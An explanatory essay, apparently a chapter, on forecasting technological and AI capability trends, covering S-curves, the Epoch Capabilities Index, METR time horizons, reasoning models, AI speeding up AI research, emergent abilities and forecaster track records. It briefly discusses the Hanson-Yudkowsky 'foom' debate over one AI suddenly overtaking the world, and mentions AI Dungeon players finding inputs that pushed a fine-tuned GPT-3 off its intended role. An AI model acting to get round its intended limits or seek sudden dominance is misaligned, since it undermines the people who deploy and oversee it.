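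This fits the common picture of a long trend as a chain of S-curves, one for each technique. The chain forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart only under strict conditions. Suppose each technique improves performance tenfold over ten years and then stops. If a new technique takes over every ten years, starting where the last one ended, performance rises a thousandfold in 30 years, or about 26% a year. If the third technique arrives five years late, performance at year 30 is only about 316 times the starting level. If it never arrives, performance stays at 100 times the starting level. A successor that arrives early or has a much higher limit would instead push performance above the trend.

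Succession therefore describes a steady trend more than it explains one, because it leaves open why successors arrive on time and why each brings a similar gain. Part of the answer is that a successor rarely has to arrive by an exact date, since people can usually get more out of the old technique at extra cost. Chip makers did this with optical lithography for more than a decade while extreme-ultraviolet machines were late. They could not extend the rise in clock speeds in the same way, and that trend ended.

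The cost of DNA sequencing did not fall steadily when one technology replaced another. Massively parallel machines had so much more room for improvement than Sanger machines that the cost fell nearly a thousandfold in four years. Solar modules went through several changes of cell design, but those changes can't have produced most of the trend in cost, since efficiency accounted for only about a quarter of the fall between 1980 and 2012.

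### The trends that people remember

Some steady trends may need no special explanation, because people pay attention to the ones that lasted. Suppose 1,000 metrics start to improve steadily, and each trend has a 50% chance of breaking in any decade. About 31 would last 50 years. Those are the ones that would get names and appear in textbook charts, but each would still have only a 50% chance of lasting another decade.

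The odds are better if some trends are more durable than others. Suppose that half of the 1,000 have a 95% chance of surviving each decade and the other half have a 50% chance. After 50 years, 96% of the surviving trends would be from the durable half, and a survivor picked at random would have a 93% chance of lasting another ten years. A long record is thus good evidence that a trend will last only to the extent that trends differ in durability. Data that exclude products whose costs never fell cannot show how much trends differ.

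Forecasts published before the outcome was known are the best protection against this bias. Moore's 1965 forecast held for the next decade. Selection can't have shaped those later figures, although it may be why people remember his forecast and not others from the 1960s. Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules also came before the prices used to test it. Carlson's curves had a name within a few years of publication, and the sequencing trend then broke twice.

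### How much the largest inventions matter

Unpredictable gains average out to a steady trend only if no single gain dominates, so forecasters need to know how much of the total comes from the largest inventions. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about this since 2008. Their debate is about whether one AI system could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, which Yudkowsky called "foom", but much of their evidence concerns innovation in general.

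Hanson thinks that most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements, which people find mostly through detailed practice rather than theory. In 2016 he pointed out that one invention can transform a product but makes much less difference to a country, so countries grow more steadily than companies. He expects an AI with abilities as broad as a whole economy's to need contributions from a great many teams. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he adds that broad innovations are rarer and usually need many small supporting ones. He also attributes most successes in AI up to 2011 to cheaper hardware and many small contributions combined.

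Yudkowsky's main example is the human brain. Humans came to dominate their close relatives, chimpanzees, which suggests to him that a modest change in how a brain works can matter enormously. Hanson replies that the ability to accumulate knowledge through culture set humans apart. Culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it, and then it brings a great deal, so humans could have come to dominate without a large improvement in the brain's design.

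Yudkowsky (2017) gives a more recent example from the board game Go in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. DeepMind's program became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. It used a single neural network and was simpler and stronger than earlier versions. It used no human games, so centuries of accumulated human knowledge about Go turned out to be unnecessary. Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years.

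Hanson answered that computer scientists have often found simple tools that beat humans at specific tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He thinks broad systems need complicated combinations of such tools. Some readers objected that the same kind of neural network had already transformed image recognition and other games, so AlphaGo Zero was the latest in a series. This objection is reasonable, and Hanson himself wrote in 2018 that two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence than one.

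He also proposed a statistical test. If large advances dominate AI research more than they do other fields, a few AI papers should receive an unusually large share of citations. Hanson cited research showing that citations follow nearly the same distribution in most fields, once each paper's count is divided by its field's average, and he expected AI to be no different. But *Lumpiness*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, points out that the typical distribution may already be very uneven, so a few advances in AI could matter far more than the rest even if AI is a typical field.

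A calculation shows why ordinary data can't easily settle the argument. This table compares two plausible distributions for the value of inventions. One is lognormal, which means the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1.1. The other is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5.

| Share of total value from | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| the largest 10% of inventions | 43% | 46% |
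| the largest 1% | 11% | 22% |
| the largest 0.01% | 0.4% | 4.6% |

The lognormal and Pareto distributions are hard to tell apart from the top tenth of inventions alone. The difference lies in inventions so rare that a field may produce one in a generation, but it greatly affects averaging. Halving the variability of a yearly total relative to its size takes four times as many inventions with the lognormal distribution and about eight times as many with the Pareto.

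Direct measurements of value are scarce and mixed. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin, in *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, studied inventions that put the web and mobile devices to new uses. Novel ones rarely succeeded but created most of the value, which counts against Hanson's generalisation. But the study concerns market success in 2013, and a company can become extremely valuable without a large technical advance. A reader of Hanson's 2016 post gave a small technical example, the program that beat the best humans at the board game Arimaa. It gained about 400 Elo points in its last year of development. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and the rest were small. Two changes would thus account for about 40% of the gain, and the others for the remaining 60%.

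Small inventions can also produce a sudden jump if they are useless until the last one is in place. Another reader gave Hanson the example of the atomic bomb, for which many separate improvements added nothing to the explosive yield until they were combined and produced about 20 kilotons. Averaging fails in such cases, even though no single invention dominates, because the gains arrive all at once. A forecaster should therefore check whether some of the improvements are useful without the rest. In a solar factory they are, since thinner wafers save money whether or not the cells become more efficient.

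No single cause dominated the fall in solar module costs, but 57% of the fall in sequencing costs between 2001 and 2022, measured on a logarithmic scale, came in the four years after October 2007, following a single change of method. In a conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offers a possible reason for the difference. He argues that the more people have already searched a field, the less likely it is that a small idea will have a big effect without a lot of further work, and he names semiconductors as an example of a large industry where this holds. Far fewer people were working on sequencing machines than on chips in 2007, so it is less surprising that a much better method was still there to find.

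## Trends in AI capability

AI was a far more crowded field in 2024 than DNA sequencing was in 2007, but one change of method still more than doubled the rate of progress on a leading measure of AI capability. Forecasters need to know how researchers construct that measure before extrapolating it, because capability isn't sold in units such as watts or megabases.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

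Researchers usually test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark is a poor long-run metric because at first every model scores close to zero, and a few years later every new model scores close to 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The index relies on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions:

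chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If b is 150 and a is 0.2, a model with an ability of 140 has a 12% chance of answering correctly, one at 150 has a 50% chance, and one at 160 has an 88% chance. Some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, so Epoch can continue the scale after a benchmark becomes too easy to distinguish the best models.

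Epoch defines the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them. Zero has no special meaning, so a score of 150 does not mean that a model is 15% more capable than one that scores 130.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the deeper objection that no measure of AI has units like degrees Celsius, where one degree is the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, since a small gain in score may bring a large gain in usefulness, or the reverse. If Lewis is right, a straight line on the index does not prove that capability is growing steadily. Forecasts of the index can still be right or wrong, but it is harder to say what a given score will allow people to do.

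### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, uses a metric with more familiar units. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group estimates it:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed.
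2. It runs the AI model on each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task takes people.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

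METR's time horizon is measured in hours, a firmer unit than index points, but it also depends on the choice of tasks and people. The price of solar modules in dollars per watt does not depend on a list of test items in this way. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in early 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The new set had 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

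The slope of the trend is less sensitive to these choices than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but it would not change the slope on a logarithmic chart. The slope would change if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

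### Reasoning models and the change of slope

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first widely available reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting models before them. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models.

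| Release | Model | Type | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Non-reasoning | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Non-reasoning | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | Reasoning | 136.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Reasoning | 150.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Reasoning | 162.5 |

When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. That is about nine months of progress at the old rate, short of the ten years that AI Impacts required for even a small discontinuity. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above an extension of the non-reasoning line. The initial jump accounts for about a quarter of that gap and the steeper slope for the rest, so a forecaster who watched only for large jumps would have missed the more important change.

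Reasoning models fit the definition of a breakthrough fairly well, since nobody could have predicted their design or release date from earlier scores. But Epoch points out that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models wrote out their reasoning, and companies used more computing power for each answer. The date of the structural break is therefore clearer than its cause.

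Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains of 2025 in mathematics, science and other fields with checkable answers came largely from techniques that did not require larger training runs. They take this as a sign that developers have more such techniques left to find. But reinforcement learning may have brought a temporary burst of progress, as massively parallel machines did for about four years in DNA sequencing. The steeper AI trend had lasted just over two years by November 2026.

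### Eight curves compared

In April 2026 Epoch tested whether progress had really accelerated, using four metrics. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was the mathematics index, and the fourth came from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch tried eight curves on each:

- one straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others
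- a line that could change slope once, at whatever date fitted best
- a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration
- a quadratic curve
- a power law
- an exponential curve
- a hyperbola

Epoch compared the curves using expanding-window testing, a form of hindcast on which overfitted curves do badly. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months.

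The two separate lines performed best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these metrics, reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test gives strong evidence of acceleration but doesn't show which curve it follows. The choice of curve matters a great deal for long forecasts, since the curves Epoch considered include a straight line and a hyperbola that reaches infinity.

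The test was also easier for the two lines than real forecasting would have been. Epoch separated out reasoning models in 2026, when their importance was already clear. A forecaster in October 2024 would have had hardly any reasoning models to fit a line to, and so no good way to estimate the new slope.

One straight line fit the WeirdML results best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training their models for these conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into human working time, using language models to estimate how long each task would take a person. It finds that this working time doubled about every five months from June 2023 to February 2026. A single curve fits the whole period well,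 so progress was already fast before reasoning models arrived.

The three metrics that accelerated mostly measure performance in programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that AI progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### The record of November 2026

Extending the reasoning trend in Epoch's data of 1 September to 9 November 2026 gives a score of about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that day, and Epoch's newsletter reported a score of 174 for it. This is at the top of the range and six points above the trend line, or about five months ahead of it.

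The comparison assumes that the scale did not change between September and November. Epoch recalculates old scores as new benchmark results come in. It scored Claude Opus 5 at 159 around the model's release in July, but at 161.6 in the September data. A similar shift in the whole scale would account for over a third of the six-point gap. A fair test would refit the line to the older models' November scores before measuring how far Fable 5.2 is above it.

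Even if the gap is real, one model is weak evidence of another structural break. About one record in 20 should land above the range by chance, and a company can release an unusually strong model without the trend getting steeper. Several more records above the line would be much stronger evidence.

### Twenty months of time horizons

METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model on its chart in March 2025, had a time horizon of one hour. A forecaster could have extended the trend from there to November 2026, 20 months later:

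forecast = 1 hour × 2^(20 / doubling time in months)

METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Using revised tasks, it found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

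| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours |
| 131 days | 25 hours |
| 3.6 months | 47 hours |
| 89 days | 115 hours |

The one-hour starting point was uncertain, with a 95% range of 32 to 106 minutes. By November 2026, that range becomes about 4 to 13 hours with a seven-month doubling time and about 25 to 83 hours with a 3.6-month doubling time. The two ranges don't overlap, so the choice of doubling time matters more than the uncertainty in the starting point. That choice also matters more in longer forecasts, as in the random walk with drift. The 3.6-month forecast is 6.5 times as high as the seven-month one after 20 months, and 42 times as high after 40 months.

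Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks. Growth from one hour to 27 hours implies a doubling every 4.2 months, close to the 4.3 months (131 days) that METR had measured for models since 2023. The match is partly luck, because the forecast and the result come from different tasks. METR could not have kept using the old tasks, because it considered their measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

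METR's estimates are noisier for models near the limit of what its tasks can measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. A forecaster who started from that model alone could be off by a large factor even with the right slope, so it is safer to fit a line through many models. METR also has to keep writing longer tasks and paying people to attempt them, which gets more expensive as models improve.

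### Computing power and better algorithms

Developers can improve a model by training it with more computing power or by using that power more efficiently. Epoch estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. Most of that growth came from higher spending. If a company's training runs use four times as much computing power each year, while a dollar buys 40% more, the company's spending per run must rise nearly threefold a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would become a $19 billion one after five years. Forecasters who extend the trend implicitly assume that this spending growth will continue, just as those who extend trends in chips assume that the industry's research effort will keep growing.

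Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computing power. Whether these improvements come from many small gains or a few large ones is directly relevant to the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how small gains can add up. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, through 82 recorded improvements that together made training 33 times as fast. That averages 4.4% per improvement. METR estimated that each 1% took about 16 hours of human work, and two leading contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. But everyone in the contest was refining the same basic design, which leaves little room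 for inventing a replacement.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues studied a longer period in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found something much closer to Yudkowsky's view. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers tested important innovations on small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of what they could explain came from the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage is modest in small models and grows with the computing power used for training.

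A single breakthrough could also produce a steady trend if its advantage grows with scale. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in a small training run, and its advantage doubles whenever training runs become ten times as large. If runs grow tenfold every 18 months, this one invention adds about 59% a year for as long as that growth continues. On a chart, the progress would look like the result of many small improvements. A forecaster who assumed it was would expect the trend to continue, but these gains would stop when companies could no longer afford larger runs.

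### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2026, the work AI models do in developing their successors became another important input. Anthropic invited METR to examine how much this work was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR spent 11 weeks with internal data, interviewed staff, and published its assessment on 5 November.

METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Taking other evidence into account, METR concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Its best guess, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a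 la IA* (2026), was that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Much of the evidence for these figures is secret, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check but said the details could help other developers go faster. Some of the public evidence is also weak. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work about 12 times as fast. METR gave these estimates little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

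The scores can also support a smaller speed-up. Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, describes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Ord allows for this jump and finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. With only a year of data, a jump is hard to tell from a steeper slope. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic had not removed from the report. That description is fair, but it means outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

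METR noted that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that Anthropic may partly have been catching up with competitors. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. However, public scores alone understate the acceleration if a company's best models are still unreleased. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that including internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

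Anthropic's earlier reasoning also suggested that AI was far from doubling overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company's estimate that this would require AI to raise productivity by roughly ten times as much as it did then. The post argues that a much smaller increase would be enough.

A technology that speeds up its own development undermines Farmer and Lafond's assumption of a constant drift. If better AI makes research faster, the drift depends on the level that the metric has already reached. Here is a simple version, in which C is the number of points gained so far and the rate of progress starts at 14 points a year and doubles with every 28 points:

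rate of progress = 14 × 2^(C/28)

| Time | Points gained at a constant rate | Points gained with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | 7.7 |
| 1 year | 14 | 17 |
| 2 years | 28 | 48 |

In this example the score grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite after 2.9 years. No real metric can do that, so something must slow progress first. After six months the two forecasts differ by less than a point, far less than the uncertainty in a typical model's score. By the time the feedback is clear in the data, a constant-drift forecast may already be badly wrong, and its error range will be too narrow because it is based on data from a period when the feedback was weak.

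Feedback does not necessarily make progress accelerate. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, yet doublings in transistor density did not come faster and faster, because each one also took more research. Feedback would accelerate AI progress only if AI sped up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If the two effects balanced, the trend would stay straight and a constant drift would still work. METR saw no bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times during the investigation and it was not confident.

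### Benchmarks and real research

Critics of these metrics mostly accept that scores are rising but dispute what the scores imply about real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial. A computer must be able to score them, so they leave little room for judgement. Few punish mistakes or limit resources, and none involves working with anyone else. He also argues that METR timed too few people and that they were unrepresentative. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that a horizon for software tasks is weak evidence about general intelligence.

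METR concedes much of this in its published answers to common questions. It describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work and says that models did worse on messier ones. Models also did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. The human completion times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be faster. But METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. It also found similar trends at 50% and 80% success. It does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

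METR has also begun to test judgement more directly. In one new exercise, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI has published some of the best evidence on real work. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often its agents completed the research tasks that staff gave them, without help:

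| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied greatly with the kind of work, so a single time horizon for "research" hides large differences. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

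Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates that models reach 80% success on real tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that real performance has improved much more slowly than those forecasts imply.

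The choice of success rate turns out to matter a great deal here. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two rows of OpenAI's table, with about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, agents improved almost as quickly on real tasks as on benchmarks, although from a much lower level. At an 80% success rate, they barely improved. Two data points give only a rough curve, and the 80% figures are less certain because they are for tasks much shorter than those in the table. Staff may also have given agents harder or vaguer tasks as the agents got better, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the October figure is close to Naam's and suggests that agents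 got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If agents' reliability on real tasks doubled every 3.6 months, as in METR's benchmark trend, it would reach today's benchmark level in about a year and a half. If it kept doubling every 19 months, it would take about eight years.

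## Forecasting particular AI abilities and achievements

Even with a perfect forecast of an AI capability index, we would still not know what models with a given score will be able to do. AI developers have long had a similar problem. They can predict a model's average error before they train it, but they often can't predict which particular skills it will have.

### Scaling laws and emergent abilities

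A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. Its error, called the loss, is −ln(p) for each word, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 5% gives a loss of 3.0, and a probability of 50% gives 0.69. The average loss falls as a power of the computing power that developers spend on training, provided they also increase the size of the model and the amount of text:

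loss = a·C^(−α)

Here C is computing power, a is a constant and α sets how quickly the loss falls as computing power grows. This relationship, called a scaling law, has the same form as Wright's law, with computing power in place of cumulative production. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by 11%, for example from 3.0 to 2.67. The probability the model typically gives the right word then rises from 5% to 6.9%.

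*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) notes that scaling laws fit the data closely over several orders of magnitude, which makes it less risky to invest in larger models. But it also shows that particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, 80% of the time.

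A smooth loss curve can hide a sudden jump in arithmetic ability because sums make up a tiny part of the text. Suppose that one word in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 90%. This improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.00003, too little to notice on a chart. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

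Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They argued that nobody can predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady improvement can look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and its errors are independent:

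| Model | Accuracy per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 3% |
| 4 | 80% | 11% |
| 5 | 90% | 35% |
| 6 | 99% | 90% |

The first three models almost always fail, so a forecaster who saw only their overall scores would have little reason to expect the sixth to succeed nine times out of ten. Someone who had measured accuracy per step would have seen a steady gain of ten points per model and could have predicted the sixth model's success. GPT-3's improvement in arithmetic also looks less abrupt when measured by accuracy per digit. If each answer has three digits, that accuracy rises from at most 22% to 43% and then 93% across the three scores.

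This argument makes emergent abilities easier to predict, but still not easy. At 98% accuracy per step, a model completes a 100-step task 13% of the time, and at 99% it does so 37% of the time. An error of one percentage point in forecasting the smooth trend in per-step accuracy therefore becomes an error of almost a factor of three in forecasting the task completion rate, which is what people care about.

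Later research suggests that scoring explains only some of the jumps. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continuous measures smooth out some jumps, but that training the same model from different random starting points can still produce two distinct groups of results. Suppose models that learn a skill score 90% and the others score 10%. If half the training runs succeed, the average is 50%, though no model scores near that. The average can rise smoothly with model size, which lets forecasters extrapolate it, but a company that can afford only one large training run still won't know which group its model will join.

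The survey also describes abilities that reasoning models gain from reinforcement learning and from searching for answers after training. A scaling law based on the original training run does not account for them.

An ability can also exist for some time before anyone notices it. Ganguli and colleagues mention AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-playing. Players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. When people discover an ability therefore depends partly on when somebody tries it.

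### Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual six-problem contest for secondary school students. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had been arguing about how suddenly AI would advance, both estimated the chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance at 8% for the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano put the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests at 4%.

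Christiano began with the hardest problems, which need problem-specific ideas and seemed very difficult for machines. He first put the chance of gold below 4%, but raised his estimate after looking at real problems and medal cutoffs, as he explained in a comment on a Manifold market on the same question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Contestants can sometimes win gold by solving four of the six problems. Some kinds of problems, including much of geometry, can be solved by mechanical methods that people would find too laborious. An AI would also have four contests to try, and might get lucky with the selection of problems in one year.

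Yudkowsky gave less detail, but said he would have to look into the matter before going much above 16%. Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky simply had a wider range of outcomes in mind, and said that an AI winning gold would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. Neither extended a trend, and Christiano thought there was practically none to extend because few people had invested in programs that prove theorems.

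In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard. They solved five problems but failed the sixth, which is usually the hardest. Christiano was therefore wrong about gold but right that the hardest problem was a separate obstacle. Several AI systems overcame that obstacle a year later, with perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad.

Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, which is one bit of evidence. An observer who had considered them equally reliable, and who took the forecasts as a fair test of their views, would now favour Yudkowsky's view by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the observer would have moved only slightly towards Christiano, who had given that outcome a probability of 92%, compared with Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano had proposed weighting their opinions this way, but then accepted that people could reasonably update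 much less, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had studied the question carefully.

It takes many such questions to tell two forecasters apart. Suppose one always says 8%, the other always says 16%, and events happen 16% of the time. An observer would need nearly 90 independent questions, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster. Both men also thought gold was unlikely, while some of the public did not. One commenter reported betting the Manifold market down from 58% to 40% in early 2022.

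Christiano also wrote down in advance what he would conclude if an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff in AI capabilities from 30% to about 50%. Stating this beforehand makes it harder to explain away a surprise later, even if the size of the update is a guess.

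### The record of other forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, ran a larger test in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI and climate, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened in AI:

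| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

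Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the formula either. FRI points out that many of the questions suited simple formulas because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The Olympiad question was different because nobody had a series of past AI scores to extend when the tournament took place.

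More recent forecasts of AI abilities have been wrong in both directions. In December 2024 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made predictions for 2025. She later wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

In January 2026 Cotra chose an easier and a harder AI achievement in each of five areas. She gave each easier one about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year, and each harder one about 20%. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly achieved two of the easier ones (playing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad) and had probably achieved a third (making a simple visual novel). It had arguably achieved one of the harder ones, mathematics worthy of a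 top journal, but was nowhere near achieving another, organising a wedding.

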